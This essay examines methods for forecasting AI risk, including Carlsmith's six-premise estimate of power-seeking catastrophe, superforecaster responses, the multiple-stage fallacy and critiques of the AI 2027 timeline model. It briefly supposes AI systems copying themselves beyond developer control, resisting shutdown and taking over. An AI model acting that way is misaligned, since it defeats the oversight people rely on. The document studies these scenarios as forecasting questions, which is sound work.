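Meehl gave a famous example of when not to follow a rule. Statistics show that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the probability that he goes near zero. No rule includes every rare fact of this kind, so it seems an expert should be free to overrule the rule in such cases.

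But experts see more broken legs than there are. Suppose a rule that makes yes-or-no predictions is right 80% of the time, and an expert reverses ten of them. Two reversals respond to real broken legs and correct errors. The other eight are false alarms. The rule is still right 80% of the time in such cases, so on average these reversals spoil about six correct predictions and fix one or two wrong ones. The expert can point to two impressive successes but has made the predictions worse overall. Reversals help only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks.

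The evidence suggests that few experts manage this. In the studies of hiring and admissions, experts were free to respond to anything unusual about an applicant and often knew things that the rule left out, but they still predicted less accurately than the rule in 24 of 25 samples. Kuncel and colleagues also report, from Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, that judges typically add little or nothing of value beyond a simple weighted sum. These results are averages over all of an expert's departures from a rule, so they could hide a few excellent ones. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice things that statistics miss, but he wanted their exceptions counted and scored like any other predictions.

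A broken leg is a good reason to overrule the statistics because anyone can verify it and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans. Some facts about AI systems come close. If testers found that System C, at the bottom of the list, had copied itself to a computer outside its developer's control, the agency should examine it at once, whatever its score. But no one can verify an expert's feeling that System C is "different somehow", or know what would follow from it. People who say that AI will break with every historical precedent are also claiming that a special fact overrides the statistics. They may be right, but we know how a broken leg affects someone's plans because many people have had one, and no one has seen what happens after a species builds something more capable than itself.

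The agency could let experts overrule the ranking only for a specific fact that they write down beforehand, and count how often this improves on the rule. The same limit should also apply when an expert wants to move a system up the list. Extra caution seems harmless, but testers have limited time, so moving one system up pushes others down. Dawes pointed out that in university admissions, making an exception for one candidate means turning away another with a higher score, who might have looked just as exceptional if anyone had checked.

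## Splitting a judgement about AI into parts

*Decomposition* means splitting a judgement into parts, estimating each part separately, and recombining the estimates. It can be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, whereas a rule that adds up cues can rank AI systems but cannot provide a probability. Someone who feels that AI will end badly can estimate how likely developers are to build systems capable of taking over, how likely those systems are to try, and how likely they are to succeed, and then multiply the answers. Simulation models of AI timelines work similarly but have many more parts.

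Splitting can be useful even if the final number is no better than a gut feeling. It exposes assumptions, so a reader can see that multiplying those three probabilities leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse an obedient AI. It also lets an engineer estimate the first part and a security specialist estimate the third. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, they can find out which part they disagree about.

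### Whether splitting makes estimates more accurate

Most experiments on decomposition have used quantities with known answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several parts that multiply to give it. The table shows typical errors for seven of the ten. An error of 1 means the estimate was exactly right, and an error of 10 means it was ten times too high or too low.

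| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate by parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| US bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved estimates for five of the six quantities that ran into millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalysed a 1988 study by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. The median error fell from 99 to 3 on six problems with very large answers, about which people disagreed widely, but rose from 1.8 to 2.3 on five that were more ordinary.

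People have little feel for very large numbers, and splitting a judgement lets them work with smaller or more familiar ones. But splitting helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet this condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total. The errors in the parts must also not all be in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people can learn to split questions up themselves, but that false beliefs about the facts can seriously bias the results. A mistaken belief about AI could distort several parts at once.

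Estimating by parts did little to reduce overconfidence. People who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. Those who estimated by parts expected 33%, and the actual figure was 9%.

Participants in these experiments estimated quantities, whereas AI forecasts usually concern probabilities. *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (1996) tested probabilities. Business students judged how likely answers to 32 general knowledge questions were, both directly and by estimating the likelihood with and without a related event. The second method was more accurate, and its results were more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. Part of the gain came from less extreme probabilities, since the method averages conditional probabilities and so pulls the result towards the middle. Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually multiply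 conditional probabilities, which pulls the result towards zero, so the students' improvement may not carry over.

According to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, few studies of real forecasting have compared people who forecast in parts with a control group that forecast the whole. In one that did, people extrapolated a series of numbers better when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. They could see the past values of the series, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

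### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely it was that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the case for worrying about AI into six premises and gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

1. *Developers can build the relevant systems at a feasible cost: 65%.* These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
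2. *There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.* His main doubt was that collections of specialised systems, none of which plans in this way, might do most of the work.
3. *It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.* Developers might remove most of the dangerous tendencies by selecting strongly against them during training.
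4. *Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.* Smaller failures might alarm people enough to prevent this.
5. *The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.* A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, so the world could still recover.
6. *This loss of power is an existential catastrophe: 95%.* Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future could disagree.

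The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen above 10%. Splitting the question did not give him a stable number, but he mainly wanted to give other people something specific to disagree with.

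*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as a set of narrower claims and examined the evidence for some of them. Readers can also replace a single number. Someone who now puts the first premise at 95% and leaves the others alone gets an overall probability of 7.5%. But they should probably revise the others too. Carlsmith was optimistic about the third premise partly because researchers might have fifty years to make progress, and a person who expects the systems within a few years cannot count on that.

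### What superforecasters answered

Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasting by superforecasters, put the same six premises to 21 of them in September 2022, and each answered alone. They and others then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, and could revise their answers until May 2023. The table compares the final medians with Carlsmith's original figures. Each running product multiplies the probabilities in that row and every row above it.

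| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

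The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the product of their probabilities for those three is twice his. For the last three, their product is about a fiftieth of his. The largest gap, a factor of eight, is on the fifth premise. To settle their disagreement, Carlsmith and the superforecasters should argue about whether people could regain control after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. They would learn little from arguing about whether safe AI is hard to build. They also disagree about the sixth premise, but that is partly an ethical question about what would make the future good.

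When the superforecasters estimated the probability that all six premises were true, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This gap could arise even if every forecaster was consistent, because the median of the forecasters' products can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first says 90% and 20%, the second says 20% and 90%, and the third says 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those gives 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%.

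Some individuals do seem to have held inconsistent opinions, unless they misunderstood a question. In the first round, one superforecaster's six answers multiplied to 0.4%, but that person's overall estimate was 15%. Another's answers multiplied to 0.007%, but their overall estimate was 5%.

Good Judgment also asked the question another way. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it existed by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for all six premises and 0.2% for the product of the medians.

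The different dates can explain some of this. A forecaster could expect a 1% risk by 2070 and another 1.4% over the following 130 years. The technologies also differ. Carlsmith's systems need to excel only at some powerful tasks, which is presumably why the superforecasters gave them an 80% chance by 2070 and AGI only 40%.

Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile. The superforecasters thought that a permanent loss of human power had only a 40% chance of counting as an existential catastrophe. If the same 40% applies to the question about AGI, a 6% chance of catastrophe requires a 15% chance that people permanently lose power. Their answers to the six premises imply a chance of only about 0.65% by 2070, given that the relevant systems exist, so the risk would have to become more than twenty times as high by 2200. That is possible if most of the danger comes long after the technology arrives,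 and the comparison is rough because it combines medians. But the superforecasters may also have given lower answers simply because the question was split into six steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps that each have an 80% chance gives about 11%. For the product to reach 90%, the steps would have to average about 99%, and few people feel comfortable giving such a high probability to a claim about the future. Someone who wants an event to look unlikely can therefore divide it into more steps.

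*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies to a blogger who estimated the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. It quotes Yudkowsky's account of three errors behind the fallacy: people avoid high probabilities, they don't change their minds enough after assuming the earlier steps happened, and they forget that an event could happen in other ways.

The second error is the hardest to notice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is bad at handling dangerous technology. If it is, each of six steps towards a catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If it isn't, each has a 30% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks 60% likely, and a forecaster who multiplies the six figures gets less than 5%. The correct answer is about 27%, because half the time the chance of all six steps happening is 53%, and otherwise it is close to zero.

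The forecaster's mistake was to use 60% for every step. Multiplication still works here if the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Once the first step has happened, the world is more likely to be the badly run kind, so the probability of the second step rises to 75%. The third is 84%, and the last three are 88%, 89% and 90%. Multiplying these by the first step's 60% gives 27%.

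Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He gave the example of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who treated Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination as a series of stages. A candidate who has survived the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so the later ones should seem easier. Carlsmith replied that a good decomposition would include the underlying cause as a separate premise, in this case that Trump is an effective campaigner. For AI, the equivalent might be that governments and companies respond badly to warnings. Carlsmith also doubted that the premises are all correlated, since how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with how well people respond to the problem.

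The third error probably matters less in Carlsmith's case. He accepted that his estimate was a lower bound because someone might, for instance, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. But the last three premises are hard to avoid, as an AI takeover would almost certainly do a trillion dollars of damage along the way. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he guessed that the routes he had left out made up no more than about half of the risk. If so, including them would at most roughly double his estimate.

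Soares suspected that the number of steps had largely determined the answer. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will say something near 50% at each step, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. But Carlsmith also got about 5% from a version with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

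Soares estimated 77% with the three premises and 69% with the six, so the extra steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he knew about the fallacy and was trying to avoid it. His estimate and Carlsmith's were 72 points apart on the same three premises. Their disagreement therefore seems to come much less from the number of steps than from what they believe about each step.

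### Making survival the chain

Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, to check whether the gloomy wording had affected his answers. In that version, humanity survives if any one of the six steps fails, and he put the probability of survival at about 95%. Soares objected that this kept the same structure, in which catastrophe needs many things to happen and survival needs only one. He offered an example in which survival needs several things to happen. To survive until 2070, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent to deal with it. Someone who wanted to sound uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

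Soares gave those figures as an illustration, not as his own view. Carlsmith found the reversal helpful but denied that survival requires all three conditions. People might, for example, solve an easy problem in less than twenty years. If humanity would survive in half of the cases where at least one condition fails, its chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 61%. Soares's chain leaves out other routes to the outcome, which is the same weakness that critics find in Carlsmith's.

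Multiplying a chain of probabilities can also overstate the risk of catastrophe, even when each estimate sounds optimistic. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* gives the example of someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of the next century. Multiplying those chances gives a 63% chance of catastrophe. This repeats the earlier error, because a world that has lived safely with superintelligence for sixty years has probably solved the problem, and its chance of surviving the next year should be well above 99%.

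None of this makes multiplication a mistake. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This is the *chain rule*, and it holds for any number of events, however they are related. If the product is wrong, at least one of the inputs is wrong. If the product is right but seems too low, it may cover only part of what people care about, such as the chance of catastrophe by one particular route.

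Refusing to split the question does not remove the difficulty either, because, as Carlsmith points out, a single overall estimate can hide how many things would have to happen. His extreme example, in reply to Soares, is a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A commenter on the *Draft report* says that good forecasters often split geopolitical questions because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Asking step by step how an argument between two countries would lead to a war usually lowers the estimate and, in the commenter's view, usually improves it.

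Listing routes to an outcome has the opposite effect. *Support theory*, developed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In particular, people tend to judge an event more likely when its description spells out ways it could happen. "AI causes a catastrophe" covers the same cases as "AI causes a catastrophe by designing a pathogen, seizing weapons, crashing the financial system or in some other way", but the second version will tend to get a higher probability because it brings to mind possibilities that people would otherwise have overlooked or given little weight.

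Support theory may help explain why AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave higher estimates of extinction risk when the question named loss of control as the cause. The theory also implies that a writer can make catastrophe look remote by listing six things that must all go wrong, or likely by listing six ways it could happen. The higher estimate isn't necessarily the biased one, since people who see no list may have forgotten real dangers.

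A forecaster can guard against this by writing down an overall estimate first, then building one chain that ends in catastrophe and another that ends in survival. If the chains cover every route to each outcome, the two final probabilities should add up to 100%. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival would have 72.5% left over, and would have to decide whether those cases end in survival, in a catastrophe that the first chain missed, or in something else. If they cannot decide, 5% does not fairly represent what they believe.

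## Whether explicit models only repeat the intuitions put into them

Someone who builds both chains still has to guess the probability of every step, and critics doubt that arithmetic improves a guess. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, subtitled "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". A forecaster can put an intuition through a model and get a number that looks like the result of analysis, even if every input was a guess.

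According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people trust a number more than a vague phrase because probabilities usually come from a sound method. Policymakers then turn the number back into a vague feeling. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view of AI techno-optimistic because she put p(doom) at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower.

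A more elaborate model can make the problem worse. Each extra input is another number for the modeller to choose, and readers find it harder to see which choices produced the answer. A modeller who expects powerful AI soon will tend to find fast growth rates plausible, and can end up with an early date without intending to deceive. A model also cannot provide the probability that it is itself wrong, so a careful forecaster still has to finish with a guess.

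Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deduction can justify a probability if the model behind it is reliable. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel and can predict everything else the thief will do. Nobody understands AI well enough to deduce a probability in this way.

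They mainly criticize the use of extinction probabilities in public policy, and they think forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable. But milestone forecasts are better for examining whether explicit models only repeat the intuitions put into them, because later events can show where a model went wrong.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group supported the story with a simulation that forecast when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as their best engineers but much faster and more cheaply.

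The simpler version of the simulation extrapolates *time horizons* measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The simulation started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while another forecaster put it at a month and a half.

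The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a steady branch, in which the doubling time stays the same, and about 40% to a faster one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the faster branch, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

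As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, which is the first doubling time divided by 0.1. Any number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever AI can do today.

A month and a half of full-time work is about 250 hours, or ten doublings from 15 minutes. The faster branch completes these in 29 months. If AI could instead handle only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, it would need another 36 doublings, but the faster branch would still reach the threshold in just under 45 months, only 15 months later. In the steady branch, those extra doublings would take more than 13 years.

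The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold also seems unimportant in the faster branch. Lifland's threshold of ten years is 80 times his colleague's month and a half, but the faster branch goes from the shorter threshold to the longer one in about eight months, compared with 28 in the steady branch.

### What an outsider found

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal worked through the code and derived the 45-month limit in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. A Reddit user had already tried cutting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, which moved the median date for a superhuman coder to 2035 but left the most likely date in the middle of 2026. Today's abilities therefore affected the forecast as a whole but had very little effect on its most likely date.

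The forecasters meant the curve to apply only up to the threshold, where the simulation stops using it. titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for this particular one. The write-up suggested that moving from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as moving from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step takes roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about a half, so a 10% reduction per doubling expresses that hunch as a number. The original simulation treated the 10% as certain. titotal was sceptical of the hunch because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

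METR's 11 available data points could not settle which curve to use. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other was still at a few months. By choosing which points to ignore and which story to believe, titotal produced six curves that arguably fitted the data. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders would arrive in less than a year, in ten years or never.

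The group preferred a more complicated version of the simulation, which began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. One forecaster's most likely date was well before the range that the curve implied. This is the clearest case of laundering in the model, because readers could easily mistake a judgement for a result from the data. titotal first called it a falsehood but withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in a table in the write-up. Lifland replied that the curve had informed the dates.

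Lifland answered the critique for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model, and dropped one argument for the faster branch because it did not support their conclusion. They accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland conceded that he had probably fitted the inputs to his existing beliefs to some extent, and that the many free choices were a reason to distrust the forecast.

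### How the forecast has changed

The group has revised its method and dates several times. The milestones in the table differ slightly, but the direction of each change is clear.

| Date | Main change | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original model | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | Coding automated in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
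| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Coding automated in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Two more methods of extrapolation | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's report on progress at Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (all authors) |

*AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's December revision, covers three stages. AI first automates coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best researchers, and finally improves itself without human help. In the closest comparison between the two models, the superhuman coder arrives five years later than in the old one. About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The old code had a bug and also assumed, without its authors noticing, that further software improvements never get harder to find. Adding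 a limit on computing power for experiments caused another year of the delay, slower growth in computing power and staff caused another, and new estimates of the inputs caused the last. The improvements to the model changed the authors' views more than new evidence did.

titotal had questioned the same part of the old model. Run backwards, its equations implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic research by only 3% to 30%. Lifland had replied that the speed-up seemed reasonable intuitively.

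By April, METR had tested several new systems, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He had also lowered his estimate of the horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, the lower horizon alone brings the forecast date for automated coding forward by about six months.

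In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They therefore added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it. Their simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed to automate coding at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considered plausible, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

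The forecast changed again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

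### The earlier dispute about brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2021 about forecasts that start from the human brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs, and in 1988 he predicted human-level AI by 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. Her median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

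Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He suspected that calculations based on this comparison produce whatever date sounds reasonable. Holden Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report was more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year.

The AI Futures Project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, because the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s more than twenty years ago. But Moravec's first predicted date was wrong, and choosing the best forecasts afterwards makes any method look better. Tom Davidson's later model in the same tradition is more useful evidence, because its output depends on more than his intuitions. It first put AGI in 2040, but gives the late 2020s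 or early 2030s when updated with the faster progress in computing power and algorithms since then.

### What can be said for explicit models

Writing a model down allows strangers to find its errors. A Reddit user could change one number in the code and rerun it, which nobody could have done with Kokotajlo's feeling about 2027. But this helps only if somebody checks the model, and that can take a while. titotal was happy to ignore *AI 2027* at first and examined it only after it kept spreading, when a large audience had already seen the graphs.

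People who refuse to build models still rely on assumptions. Someone who feels that AI will automate coding by 2028 is assuming something about how fast AI is improving and how far it has to go, even if they cannot say what. They gain nothing by leaving these assumptions unstated. The AI Futures Project took months to notice an assumption in its own code, and would probably have found it even harder to notice in someone's head.

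This is a good answer to anyone who would replace the model with a gut feeling, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should restrict AI based on guesses, whether those come from a model or from intuition. An intuition can also contain information that a model omits. Kokotajlo says that an earlier forecast of his, which held up well, was almost entirely intuitive.

Even a flawed model may help people decide what to do. Lifland defended the 2025 model as the least bad one available, and a corrected version still put the chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. A company that needs a year to protect its systems from theft could reasonably start even if the chance were 10%, so it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 25% or 40%. But a student who gives up a medical degree because they expect superintelligence to arrive first is relying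 on the model much more heavily. titotal objects most to decisions like the student's, and recommends plans that make sense however AI develops.

A reader of the exchange suggested using such models more modestly, to check that a view doesn't conflict with known trends. This can rule out some views, but titotal's six curves suggest it won't rule out many. If a forecaster can choose the shape of the trend, views as different as "next year" and "never" can both pass.

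### Telling analysis from laundering

If a model only repeats an intuition, its result should never surprise the person who built it. The evidence about the 2025 model is mixed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo then moved his median later, to 2028, largely because of the model. In December 2025 he noticed that the new model conflicted with his intuition, concluded that his intuition was probably wrong, and mostly followed the model.

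By this test, the December model did more than repeat Kokotajlo's intuition, but it may have moved his forecast in the wrong direction. His intuition had been that events would follow *AI 2027* a year or two late. Less than a year later, METR's report implied that AI was already speeding up research more than the story had predicted for that date. If the new forecast of 2027 is correct, his intuition was more accurate than the model.

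Readers can also ask which inputs drive the answer and whether anyone has measured them. In the 2025 model, the starting horizon, which METR had measured, hardly affected the faster branch. The 10% reduction mattered a great deal, but nobody had measured it. In December 2025, the forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a steady one and changed nothing else, the predicted date for the automation of coding moved from 2029 to 2034. Estimates of coding uplift depend less on the shape of a curve, but much of the evidence for them comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate their own speed-up.

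METR's November estimate is a better-grounded input, but it doesn't support every conclusion people have drawn from it. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think that AI will get stuck after it automates AI research, for instance because data on other kinds of work is hard to collect, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

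Another warning sign is an input that changes after the author has seen the result. The AI Futures Project says its members tried not to look at results while choosing inputs for the August revision, but that subconscious bias was possible. It also says Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. The forecasters could reduce this risk by publishing their inputs before running the model. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if a different person had chosen the inputs for each. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts have also not moved closer together, which suggests how much still depends on personal judgement. Lifland called this "somewhat concerning" in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

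A model should also fit data that its author did not use to build it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measures of AI progress had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the story. Time horizons were closer to the forecast, growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the story's dates. However, this does little to support the model's faster branch. Leaving aside any help from AI in research, the steady branch gives a horizon of 95 minutes after one year and the faster branch gives 115, a difference that measurement error could easily hide, so the first year of data could not distinguish between them. After three years they give 64 hours and about 10,000 hours, and the choice between them largely determined the forecast.

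The November result was a more demanding test, and the August model did badly on it. Its authors acknowledged this and listed possible reasons. They kept using the model but discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Only a small minority of runs happened to match, so that date needs support from elsewhere. Simpler extrapolations put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of them also depend on METR's estimate, so they are not independent evidence.

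Forecasts of extinction cannot be tested this way in time to be useful. Carlsmith's premises, for example, could pass the tests for surprise and for changing inputs afterwards, but nobody has measured the probabilities that matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor's charge is therefore much harder to answer for extinction than for coding, where the model's authors learned within three months that they were wrong.

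## Finding short-term predictions that separate long-run views

People who disagree about extinction cannot wait for the outcome, but they can look for earlier events whose probability they also disagree about. Suppose worried forecasters give a 60% chance that an AI system will resist being shut down outside a laboratory by 2030, and their critics give it 20%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the worried forecasters. If it doesn't, the ratio is 80/40, or 2, in favour of the critics. An observer who began with even odds would then give the worried forecasters a 75% chance of being right if the event happened and 33% if it didn't. If both sides had said 60%, the observer would learn nothing about who is right, however alarming the event. Experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament often agreed in this way about short-term developments in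 AI while disagreeing about extinction.

The event also has to be reasonably likely. Suppose the worried forecasters give a 2% chance that AI will kill a thousand people by 2030 and the critics give 0.1%. If it happens, the ratio is 20 in the worried forecasters' favour. But it probably won't happen, in which case the ratio is only about 1.02 in the critics' favour. Both sides will therefore almost certainly reach 2030 without settling their disagreement.

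### Measuring what an answer is worth

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. The Forecasting Research Institute has used two measures to tell good cruxes from bad ones. The first, *value of information*, is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to improve a person's forecast of another.

Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and sees a 20% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign appears, their estimate will rise to 30%. If it does not, their estimate will fall to 5%. These figures are consistent with their current estimate because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

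A forecaster who believes a probability *p* expects a Brier score of *p* × (1 − *p*). At 10% that is 0.09. If the warning sign appears, the probability rises to 30% and the expected score becomes 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If it does not, the probability falls to 5% and the expected score becomes 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Weighted by the 20% chance that the sign appears and the 80% chance that it does not, the average is 0.08. Learning whether the sign appears therefore improves the expected score by 0.01. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would improve it by the full 0.09, so the warning sign provides about 11% of the value of perfect information.

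The same result follows from a formula. If *c* is the chance of the event, *h* and *l* are the risk if it happens and if it does not, and *r* is the risk now, then

share of perfect information = *c* × (1 − *c*) × (*h* − *l*)² / (*r* × (1 − *r*))

If the warning sign would still raise the risk to 30% but had only a 1% chance of appearing, the share would fall to about 0.45%. The question would then be about twenty-five times less useful, although the sign would be only twenty times rarer.

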